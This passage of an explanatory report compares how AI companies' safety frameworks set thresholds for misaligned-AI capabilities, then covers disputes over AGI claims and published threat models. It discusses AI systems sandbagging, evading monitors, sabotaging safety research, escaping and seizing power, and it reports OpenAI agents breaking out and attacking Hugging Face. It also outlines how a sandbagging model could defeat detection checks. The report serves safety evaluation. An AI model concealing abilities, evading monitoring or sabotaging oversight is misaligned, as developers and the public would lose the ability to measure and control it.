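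Google doesn't have to stop training a model that reaches the threshold, but it must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security systems. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can also accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities, so the decision can depend on propensity even though the threshold measures capability.

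In the April 2026 version, Google merged misalignment, which had been a separate, exploratory area, with AI research. It placed the stealth threshold in a new class of "tracked" levels, for harms that are significant but not severe. Google expects misalignment to become a severe risk at the higher levels, which measure a model's ability to accelerate or automate AI research. A model that is excellent at stealth but mediocre at research would therefore stay in the less demanding class. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new class an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

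### Autonomy

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings combines autonomy, subterfuge and access. An AI meets it when these together make it plausible that the AI could, if directed to, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or alter the evidence about their safety.

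A company can cross this threshold by giving an existing model more permissions, so the threshold is a poor measure of capability. It is still a good measure of risk, because a model needs access to a system to sabotage it.

Anthropic responds by publishing reports every three to six months that describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI will not carry out such sabotage. At first, developers can argue mainly that the AI isn't capable of it. As that becomes harder to defend, they will need other evidence, such as limits on access, code review and tests of the AI's propensity to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

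Before 2026, Anthropic required a case about misaligned goals only when a model crossed a threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it said that confidently showing a model was below that threshold was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

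OpenAI treats "Long-range Autonomy" as a research category, meaning it studies the skill but has not set a threshold for it. It defines the skill as carrying out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack. If a model has this skill and also reaches a high level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment.

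OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, has levels for loss of control. It calls these levels exploratory, except those for risks from AI self-improvement.

| Tier | Autonomy | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but not as well as an expert | Deceives people only in narrow situations with a lot of prompting |
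| 2 | Has about as much impact as an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, for extended periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

It isn't clear how to rate an AI whose autonomy and concealment belong in different tiers. An AI with Tier 3 concealment and Tier 1 autonomy couldn't carry out a long plan alone, but it might pass every safety test and then be given more responsibility than it should have. Rating each column separately would avoid this problem.

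### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI runs and sustains copies of itself without human help. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could do this. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that prompted only more evaluation and faster preparation. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the original level did not justify the stronger safeguards. The current policy doesn't list replication among its thresholds.

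The explanation is reasonable. Anthropic's autonomy tests at the time used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and by METR's measure leading models entered this range in 2025. A model that can set up a rented server isn't dangerous for that reason alone, since it also has to pay for the server and avoid being shut down. But Anthropic could have raised the threshold instead. Without a threshold, the policy doesn't automatically require a response when a model becomes able to keep itself running outside the company.

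OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split its "Model Autonomy" category into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication. It kept thresholds only for self-improvement, which it considered a distinct and possibly irreversible risk with its own tests. It moved the other two to research categories because their threat models were not mature enough. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

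OpenAI's definition of replication is demanding. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. It must also do this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories, such as hacking. If research shows that the danger is real, OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category with its own thresholds.

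Google has no threshold for replication. It recommends strong security for models that can accelerate or automate AI research, and notes that such security also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company.

### What the thresholds cover

The table shows which named skills correspond to each step of the four-step example.

| Step | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | Stealth and situational awareness | Subterfuge, as part of the misalignment threshold | Underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards (research categories) |
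| Sabotage | AI research | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, AI research | AI self-improvement, undermining safeguards |
| Spread | Cyberattack, for misuse by people | None | Cybersecurity, replication (research category) |
| Prevail | Manipulation, for misuse by people | None | Long-range autonomy (research category), Tier 3 of loss of control |

Named skills match these steps much more directly than a percentile or a job title does. Evaluators can also test many of these skills early, because a model may be able to find security flaws long before it could defeat an attempt to shut it down. Coverage is weakest for the last two steps, where the companies mostly have either thresholds for misuse by people or no thresholds.

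A threshold written partly for misuse can also help with misalignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

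In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of Astra's training and evaluation continued in more isolated environments. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, and estimated that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed for the work it covers. Most of these measures would restrain a misaligned model as well as a malicious user.

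The timing is less encouraging, because OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level. Either a breakout takes less skill than that level requires, or OpenAI's ratings lagged behind its models' abilities.

### Routes nobody listed

A list of dangerous skills can only cover threats that somebody has thought of. Google sets its critical levels by analyzing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and finding the minimum capabilities each one requires. If a model reaches none of these thresholds, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to such harm. However, the model might still contribute to severe harm through a path the analysis missed.

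A list of hacking skills might include finding flaws in software but not breaking the cryptography the software relies on. Claude found an attack on the signature scheme HAWK, which was not in use at the time. But an AI that could forge the signatures on ordinary software updates could spread to many computers without finding any programming errors.

Companies can also remove a skill for reasons that don't apply to every threat model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because the risk didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and because it believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions. This argument is sensible for political propaganda but much less relevant to an AI persuading one engineer to share a password. OpenAI does, however, mention such attacks in its definition of long-range autonomy.

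A partial solution is to test for skills that many routes share. Almost any plan that takes months inside a company requires concealment, so evidence that an AI can't conceal its actions is also evidence against long plans that nobody has imagined. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden attack that is over before anyone can respond.

Developers can also look for general improvement. When Google updates a model, it uses general benchmarks to help decide whether to repeat the more specific tests. A large jump in overall ability is therefore a reason to retest, even if nobody can name the skill that changed.

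A more radical solution is to require a safety argument instead of a set of test results. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because fixed tests could miss emerging risks, and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, proposed structured safety documentation before any leading reinforcement learning run continues, whatever level the model has reached. Requiring an argument makes it harder to overlook an unlisted route, but judges are more likely to disagree about an argument than about test results. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

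### Skills that combine

An AI may stay below every threshold and still be able to combine its skills into something dangerous. For example, suppose a model can copy itself but needs some ordinary hacking to do it, and isn't good enough at hacking to reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition of replication arguably excludes the model because it uses hacking, so neither category would cover it.

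OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get past monitoring and confinement, which would undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

The usual reply is to give the model a combined task, such as a simulated breakout from start to finish, but these tests can miss abilities too. Suppose a breakout has five stages, and a model succeeds at each one 60 percent of the time. If the stages are independent, it will complete all five in about 8 percent of attempts (0.6⁵). Evaluators who run the full test 20 times then have about a 20 percent chance of seeing no successes, and they might conclude that the model can't break out.

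If testers also start some runs from each stage, as though the model had already completed the earlier ones, they will see it succeed at every stage and can multiply the success rates to estimate the chance of a full breakout. The two kinds of test complement each other, because runs from each stage measure how well the model does each part and full runs test whether it can connect them.

### Models that underperform

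A test can underestimate an AI's abilities even when the AI isn't trying to fail. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods for getting the best from a model, such as letting it write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing with the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but it still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

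Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with, especially for thresholds on concealment, because an AI that is good at concealment could hide that skill. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous skill. Models without the skill fail the test 95 percent of the time, and models with it that don't sandbag fail only 10 percent of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the skill drops to about 1 percent. But if a model with the skill would sandbag, so that it fails 80 percent of the time, the probability only drops to about 9 percent, and the evaluators learn almost nothing from the test.

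Evaluators can detect some crude sandbagging from scores well below chance. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and has only about a one in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Evaluators can also compare scores when the model does and doesn't have a reason to fail, or train it briefly on a few correct answers. If the training raises its score far more than so few examples could explain, the model probably had the skill already.

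A careful model could defeat some of these checks by imitating a weaker model's mistakes or by recognizing which version of a test has consequences. Finding no sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence than finding it.

Safety margins are a simpler precaution. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, except those for stealth, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next assessment. The faster models improve, the larger the margin must be. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months, so a company that tests twice a year would need at least a threefold margin on that scale. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer in scaling, but dropped the figure because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

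A margin can allow for rapid progress or a mediocre harness, but not for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms can score below any alert threshold. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a test that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. For example, if a model writes excellent security software but fails simple hacking tests, evaluators could base the upper bound on the quality of that software. OpenAI has already treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had, even though it had no direct evidence.

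## Disputes over whether a level has been reached

People can look at the same test results and disagree about whether an AI has reached a level. The most public dispute of this kind began in September 2026, when leaders of two large companies announced that AGI had arrived, or was arriving, with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, someone at the briefing asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual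 concept".

Brockman was no more definite about which model counted as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that one of three models, the previous one, Astra or the next, would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that he saw computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary software as a person would, as a possible start of the AGI era.

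Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) reports that he had made the same claim in March, and TechSpot notes that he based the earlier claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On the day of his September post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

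Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian critics who disagreed with Brockman. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, a prediction that could be tested within days. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. Testing couldn't settle her objection until people agreed on a definition.

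A week after the release, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, assessed Astra against tests of AGI proposed since the 1950s. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The older tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, which asks whether a machine can converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether it can create something its designers can't account for. For both, the society had to rely on evidence about earlier GPT models. Astra scored very high on some newer tests, such as the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (97.6 percent), and lower on others, such as AutomationBench (41.4 percent). Nobody had directly tested it on some other abilities that researchers consider part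 of general intelligence.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and the company had then used Astra to formalize and verify it. If the proof counts as evidence about AGI, it should therefore count for the internal model.

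Two less famous statements from the launch matter more for the four-step example, and neither depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, which is relevant to whether an AI could spread. On concealment, it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

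### One model, two scores

Brockman drew attention to Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation defines an AGI as a system that could learn anything people can learn, with no more experience than they need. ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

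ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model, one from a standard harness and one from an adapted harness. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI sells to any developer.

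| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3 percent | 100 percent |

GPT-6 Astra's higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. In the adapted harness, the model scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

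Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits the outlet had published this comparison itself, and explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement.

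Scores depend on the reasoning effort setting as well as the harness. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels, and its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard harness but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the adapted one. Someone who can choose the setting after seeing the results has a lot of influence over the headline score.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Astra did not meet this criterion. But a threat model depends on what an AI can do with the tools it will have, and an AI working for its own developer would have the developer's best harness. A safety team should therefore pay more attention to the 99.9 percent score, even if it is a less fair comparison between companies.

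Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after testing Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The Next Web reported that Astra did no better than the model it replaced on another measure, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Astra scored 61. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97 percent, so if a near-perfect score meant AGI, three companies would have built it.

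### What earlier claims meant

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in an essay that AGI had already arrived. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, they considered language models general because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, even if they did many of those things badly. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

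This claim is only about generality. On Google DeepMind's grid, it means that the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI, which is how Morris and colleagues rated them. People who require AGI to match skilled professionals can accept every fact in the essay without agreeing that those chatbots were AGI.

Musser also quotes two pioneers of AGI research who want more than generality. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. A similar argument followed a 2023 paper that claimed an early leading model showed "sparks" of AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, people mostly agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

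### Moving the goalposts

People who believe that AGI has arrived often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, that is, raising the standard whenever AI meets it. Musser describes a long history of this, in which researchers redrew the boundary between human and machine intelligence after computers won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. But a standard can change for good reasons, and some skeptics never accepted the old one.

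A good reason to dispute a result is that the test measured the wrong thing. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games, so Sol had to work out each game afresh every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol produced about a sixth as much text and its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, which suggests that the harness caused part of the low score.

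OpenAI had an interest in this correction, but anyone could check it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. His rule can be applied without knowing which company will benefit, which is a useful sign that a change is a correction.

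The standard for AGI has risen since AI met an earlier version of it. Chatbots are AGI in the original sense because they aren't narrow, but Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence. Such a change is dangerous when safeguards depend on the word. If a company had promised in 2020 to monitor its models closely "once we have AGI", each rise in the standard would have let it postpone the monitoring.

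Forrester accuses Marcus of raising the standard in this way. Marcus helped develop the definition of AGI in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. But in response to Huang, he pointed to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, though Forrester thinks several of them require something closer to superintelligence.

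The dates don't support the accusation. Marcus and Brundage agreed on their tasks at the end of 2024, before the definition appeared in October 2025, and neither Huang nor Brockman argued that Astra met that definition. Marcus is a better example of someone who never shared the standard behind the announcements. It is still fair to ask him which of his two standards he means by AGI, since an AI could meet only the easier one.

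Companies can also make a standard easier to meet. The economic definition in OpenAI's charter is much more definite than Brockman's "most people's AGI threshold". Aguilera Briones notes that people who claim AGI has arrived often choose the tasks that support their claim only after the systems exist. This has the same flaw as raising the standard afterward, because in both cases someone sets it knowing which systems will pass.

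### When money depends on the answer

For years, a declaration of AGI could have changed how OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, shared technology and revenue. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

| Date | How the companies would recognize AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the definition in OpenAI's charter | Microsoft's right to sell products based on OpenAI's technology |
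| 2023 agreement | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors could receive | The same right |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's revenue payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | The announcement doesn't mention AGI | Apparently nothing |

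The profit test, which The Information reported in December 2024, is easier to apply than "most economically valuable work". But it refers to the ability to generate profit, so the companies could still have argued over forecasts. It is also nearly useless for threat models. A harmless shopping assistant might earn $100 billion, while a model that could carry out all four steps of the example might earn nothing because its developer kept it for internal use.

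The panel was an improvement because it left the decision to outsiders, but OpenAI (2025) announced it without naming its members or publishing the definition of AGI they would apply. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have stopped once the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object.

Under the current terms, announced by OpenAI (2026) in April, the payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. His announcement of the "AGI era" therefore had no contractual consequences for OpenAI and needed nobody's approval, so it is weaker evidence of AGI than a verified declaration would have been.

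Outsiders can't check whether a trigger has been met if they can't read its definition. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and GeekWire reports that an undisclosed milestone could oblige it to pay $35 billion of that within five business days. Some journalists guessed the milestone was AGI. Altman said OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI, but the public filing leaves out the milestone's definition.

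### When safeguards depend on the answer

Developers usually judge for themselves whether their models have reached the thresholds in their safety policies. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and, Axios reported, slowed its release to add safety testing once it had determined that the model could reach that threshold. The rating is fairly credible because a company probably loses more by delaying its most important product than it gains from the publicity of calling it dangerously capable.

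Thresholds for AI research are harder to judge. In its system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI has to assess whether the model helps researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and Anthropic has to judge whether AI progress has doubled. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was almost exactly at the threshold, with a plausible range extending well above and below it. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but someone who wanted firm proof could argue from the same estimate that the question was still open.

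The company doesn't have to be sure before it acts. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of applying safeguards needlessly, and H the harm from leaving them out when they are needed. Safeguards are worth applying if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If the harm H is nine times the cost C, the company should apply the safeguards whenever p is above 10 percent. When the estimate is right at the threshold, p is roughly one half, so safeguards are worthwhile if H is larger than C.

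A contract needs a different standard of proof. A company that would save billions of dollars by declaring AGI should have to show that the claim is probably true. The same evidence can therefore be strong enough to require safeguards but too weak to end a revenue agreement. People who argue over "whether we have reached AGI" tend to overlook this difference because they look for one answer for every purpose.

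### A proposal for judging AGI claims

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI before anyone applies them. A reviewer rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria: whether people can test it, whether it requires real generality, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies which humans the AI is compared with, and whether its rules are stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the result and who can revise the rules. The public should know if an author has an interest in the definition, though that interest doesn't make the definition false.

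Aguilera Briones demonstrated the procedure on the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Whether the claim holds depends on what the definition of AGI includes.

| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict, on evidence from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than people at many tasks" | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
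| Replacement of human labor | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Position on a scale | Google DeepMind's grid | Only Emerging AGI |
| A full profile of human abilities | The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | ARC-AGI | No, because the best competition entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 |

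The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the "well-educated adult" from the demanding fourth definition but the lenient test from the first.

The main evidence for the last verdict no longer holds, because ARC Prize's results list GPT-6 at 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. Nobody has independently confirmed the procedure, since Aguilera Briones chose, rated and applied the definitions alone. It also doesn't establish which definition to use. Its main benefit is that two opponents who completed it would know whether they disagreed about the AI or about the standard.

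Majumdar is more pessimistic about certification. He argues that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of performance and the resources. Even then, he proves that no algorithm can correctly certify every possible system, though a judge could still reach a reasonable verdict on one system from a large sample of tests.

### Making a level harder to dispute

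Suppose an AI company promises extra isolation for any model "capable of breaking out of a secure environment". The company and its critics could argue for months over whether a model fits that description. A more precise promise might apply to any model that succeeds in at least 2 of 20 runs of a particular breakout test, version 1, dated January 2027. Each run could cost up to $10,000, and a named outside evaluator would decide within two weeks whether the model had reached the threshold.

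The date and version number prevent either side from choosing tasks after seeing the results. The company must also name the harness and the reasoning setting in advance, or agree to count the best result from a published list. Otherwise it could report a score like Astra's 62.7 percent to avoid safeguards and one like the 99.9 percent to impress customers.

However, a fixed harness becomes outdated. Nvidia built a new harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, up from a score of 30.2 percent, according to The Next Web. A company that kept testing with last year's harness would get scores it could compare with earlier ones, but it would underestimate the danger. It should keep the old harness for comparisons and also test with the best new one when deciding on safeguards.

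The judge needs access to the evidence as well as independence. Outsiders may not see all of that evidence, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. But naming the judge at least makes clear whose verdict counts while outsiders keep arguing.

Even a careful test will need changes, and the rules for changing it should be set before anyone knows whom a change will help. After Astra's release, OpenAI altered five figures in its launch announcement. The Next Web reports that the model's published hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI suggested that companies should have to state what changed whenever they revise a published score. When the test is for a safety threshold, the company should also rerun the old model on the new version of the test and keep the model's safeguards in place until the judge has ruled on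 the new result.

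## How published threat models state the capability they need

A capability level matters for safety only if some threat model depends on it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, a report on power-seeking AI, a scenario by a group of forecasters and a popular book all describe how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, but each starts from a different kind of level.

### An illustrative percentile

Shah and colleagues plan for Exceptional AGI, which matches the "99th percentile of skilled adults" on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They chose this level "for illustrative purposes". They explain that different harms need different abilities, so nobody can pinpoint one level at which all the risks will emerge.

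Little in the plan depends on the percentile. Concealment depends on the gap between the AI and its overseer, because supervision gets harder as that gap widens. An AI at the 90th percentile of programmers, well short of Exceptional, might fool a reviewer at the 60th, while an AI at the 99th might not fool a better reviewer who has good tools. Shah and colleagues hope to narrow the gap with "amplified oversight", for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge.

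A lower capability level would probably be enough for sabotage. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much the same kinds of AI research as people for the foreseeable future, and an AI can do that research without reaching the 99th percentile in law or medicine. They also point to an affordance that matters for spreading, since a misaligned AI could copy its own weights out of the company more easily if it had tools for scanning networks.

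The plan sets aside two risks. One is goal drift, in which an AI learns so much while running that its concepts change and its goals change with them. This could undo whatever safety its training had produced. Shah and colleagues deferred the problem because the AI of early 2025 was much worse than people at this kind of learning, and they cited the ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of it. They recommended monitoring this ability so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible. Models have since scored above 95 percent on later versions of the benchmark, at least with a suitable harness. These scores weaken one reason for waiting, though they don't show that an AI's goals will drift.

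The chosen level is also hard to reconcile with this exclusion. Google DeepMind's grid includes learning new skills among the tasks a general system should be able to do, so an AI at the 99th percentile on most tasks might well learn fast enough for its goals to drift.

The plan also excludes novel risks from superintelligence. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, which should leave time to update the plan. But they make no assumption about how long that progress will take. If AI speeds up research enough, developers could move within months from a level the plan covers to one it doesn't.

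### Three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The first is that people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems with three properties:

1. Advanced capability: the system "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
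2. Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
3. Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A system with strategic awareness could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

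Carlsmith deliberately set a low capability threshold. It doesn't require superintelligence or human-level ability at everything, and a group of smaller systems can meet it together. He wanted a level that is necessary for the danger, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient. He also chose not to use transformative AI as the threshold, because a change that large is what he was trying to forecast.

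Concealment relies mostly on the second and third properties. An AI that wants to be released and understands what its testers are looking for has a reason to behave well during tests. Carlsmith suggests that the awareness that makes power attractive to an AI may be closely related to the awareness that helps it avoid getting caught. If so, the period in which AIs seek power clumsily enough for people to notice might be short.

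Spreading and prevailing rely more on advanced capability, but the capability bar for them may be too low. Carlsmith points out that an AI can outperform the best individuals and still lose to the best organizations, which will have AI of their own. An AI's hacking also has to succeed against the defenses in place at the time. For sabotage, the bar is probably too high, because an AI doesn't have to outperform the best researcher to get a fault past a busy reviewer.

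Two of Carlsmith's three properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness, depend partly on what a system tends to do, as well as on what it can do. An AI that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner unless it uses plans to choose its own actions. An AI that knows all about power lacks strategic awareness if it doesn't use that knowledge when it plans. Including these tendencies brings Carlsmith's level closer to what his argument requires, but an ordinary capability test can't establish that a system has reached it.

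### A different level for each step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models automate more and more of its research. In the ending where the company keeps racing, the models eventually take over.

| Date in the story | Model | Ability in AI research | What it could do or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as top experts at engineering, but only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in research taste | Might survive and copy itself if it escaped |
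| March and April 2027 | Agent-3 | A superhuman coder | Flatters users and covers up its failures |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | "Qualitatively better at AI research than any human" | Hides its aims and sabotages safety research |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Twice as far above the best human genius as the genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist | Wins the trust of the company and the government |

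The models in AI 2027 gain the ability to spread before the other capabilities, but they don't use it to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a misaligned AI would usually lose more than it gained by escaping, because an AI that stays and seems trustworthy may get to design its successor. They admit they could be wrong, for instance if the AI finds it hard to pass its aims on to the successor. In the story, people spread Agent-5 themselves when they give it to officials and military leaders.

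In the AI 2027 scenario, sabotage starts with Agent-4. It could probably start earlier, since people already need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, but Agent-3 lacks a settled aim that conflicts with its developer's. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes the models as becoming more coherently misaligned over time. The starting date for sabotage therefore reflects a change in the models' propensity as well as their ability.

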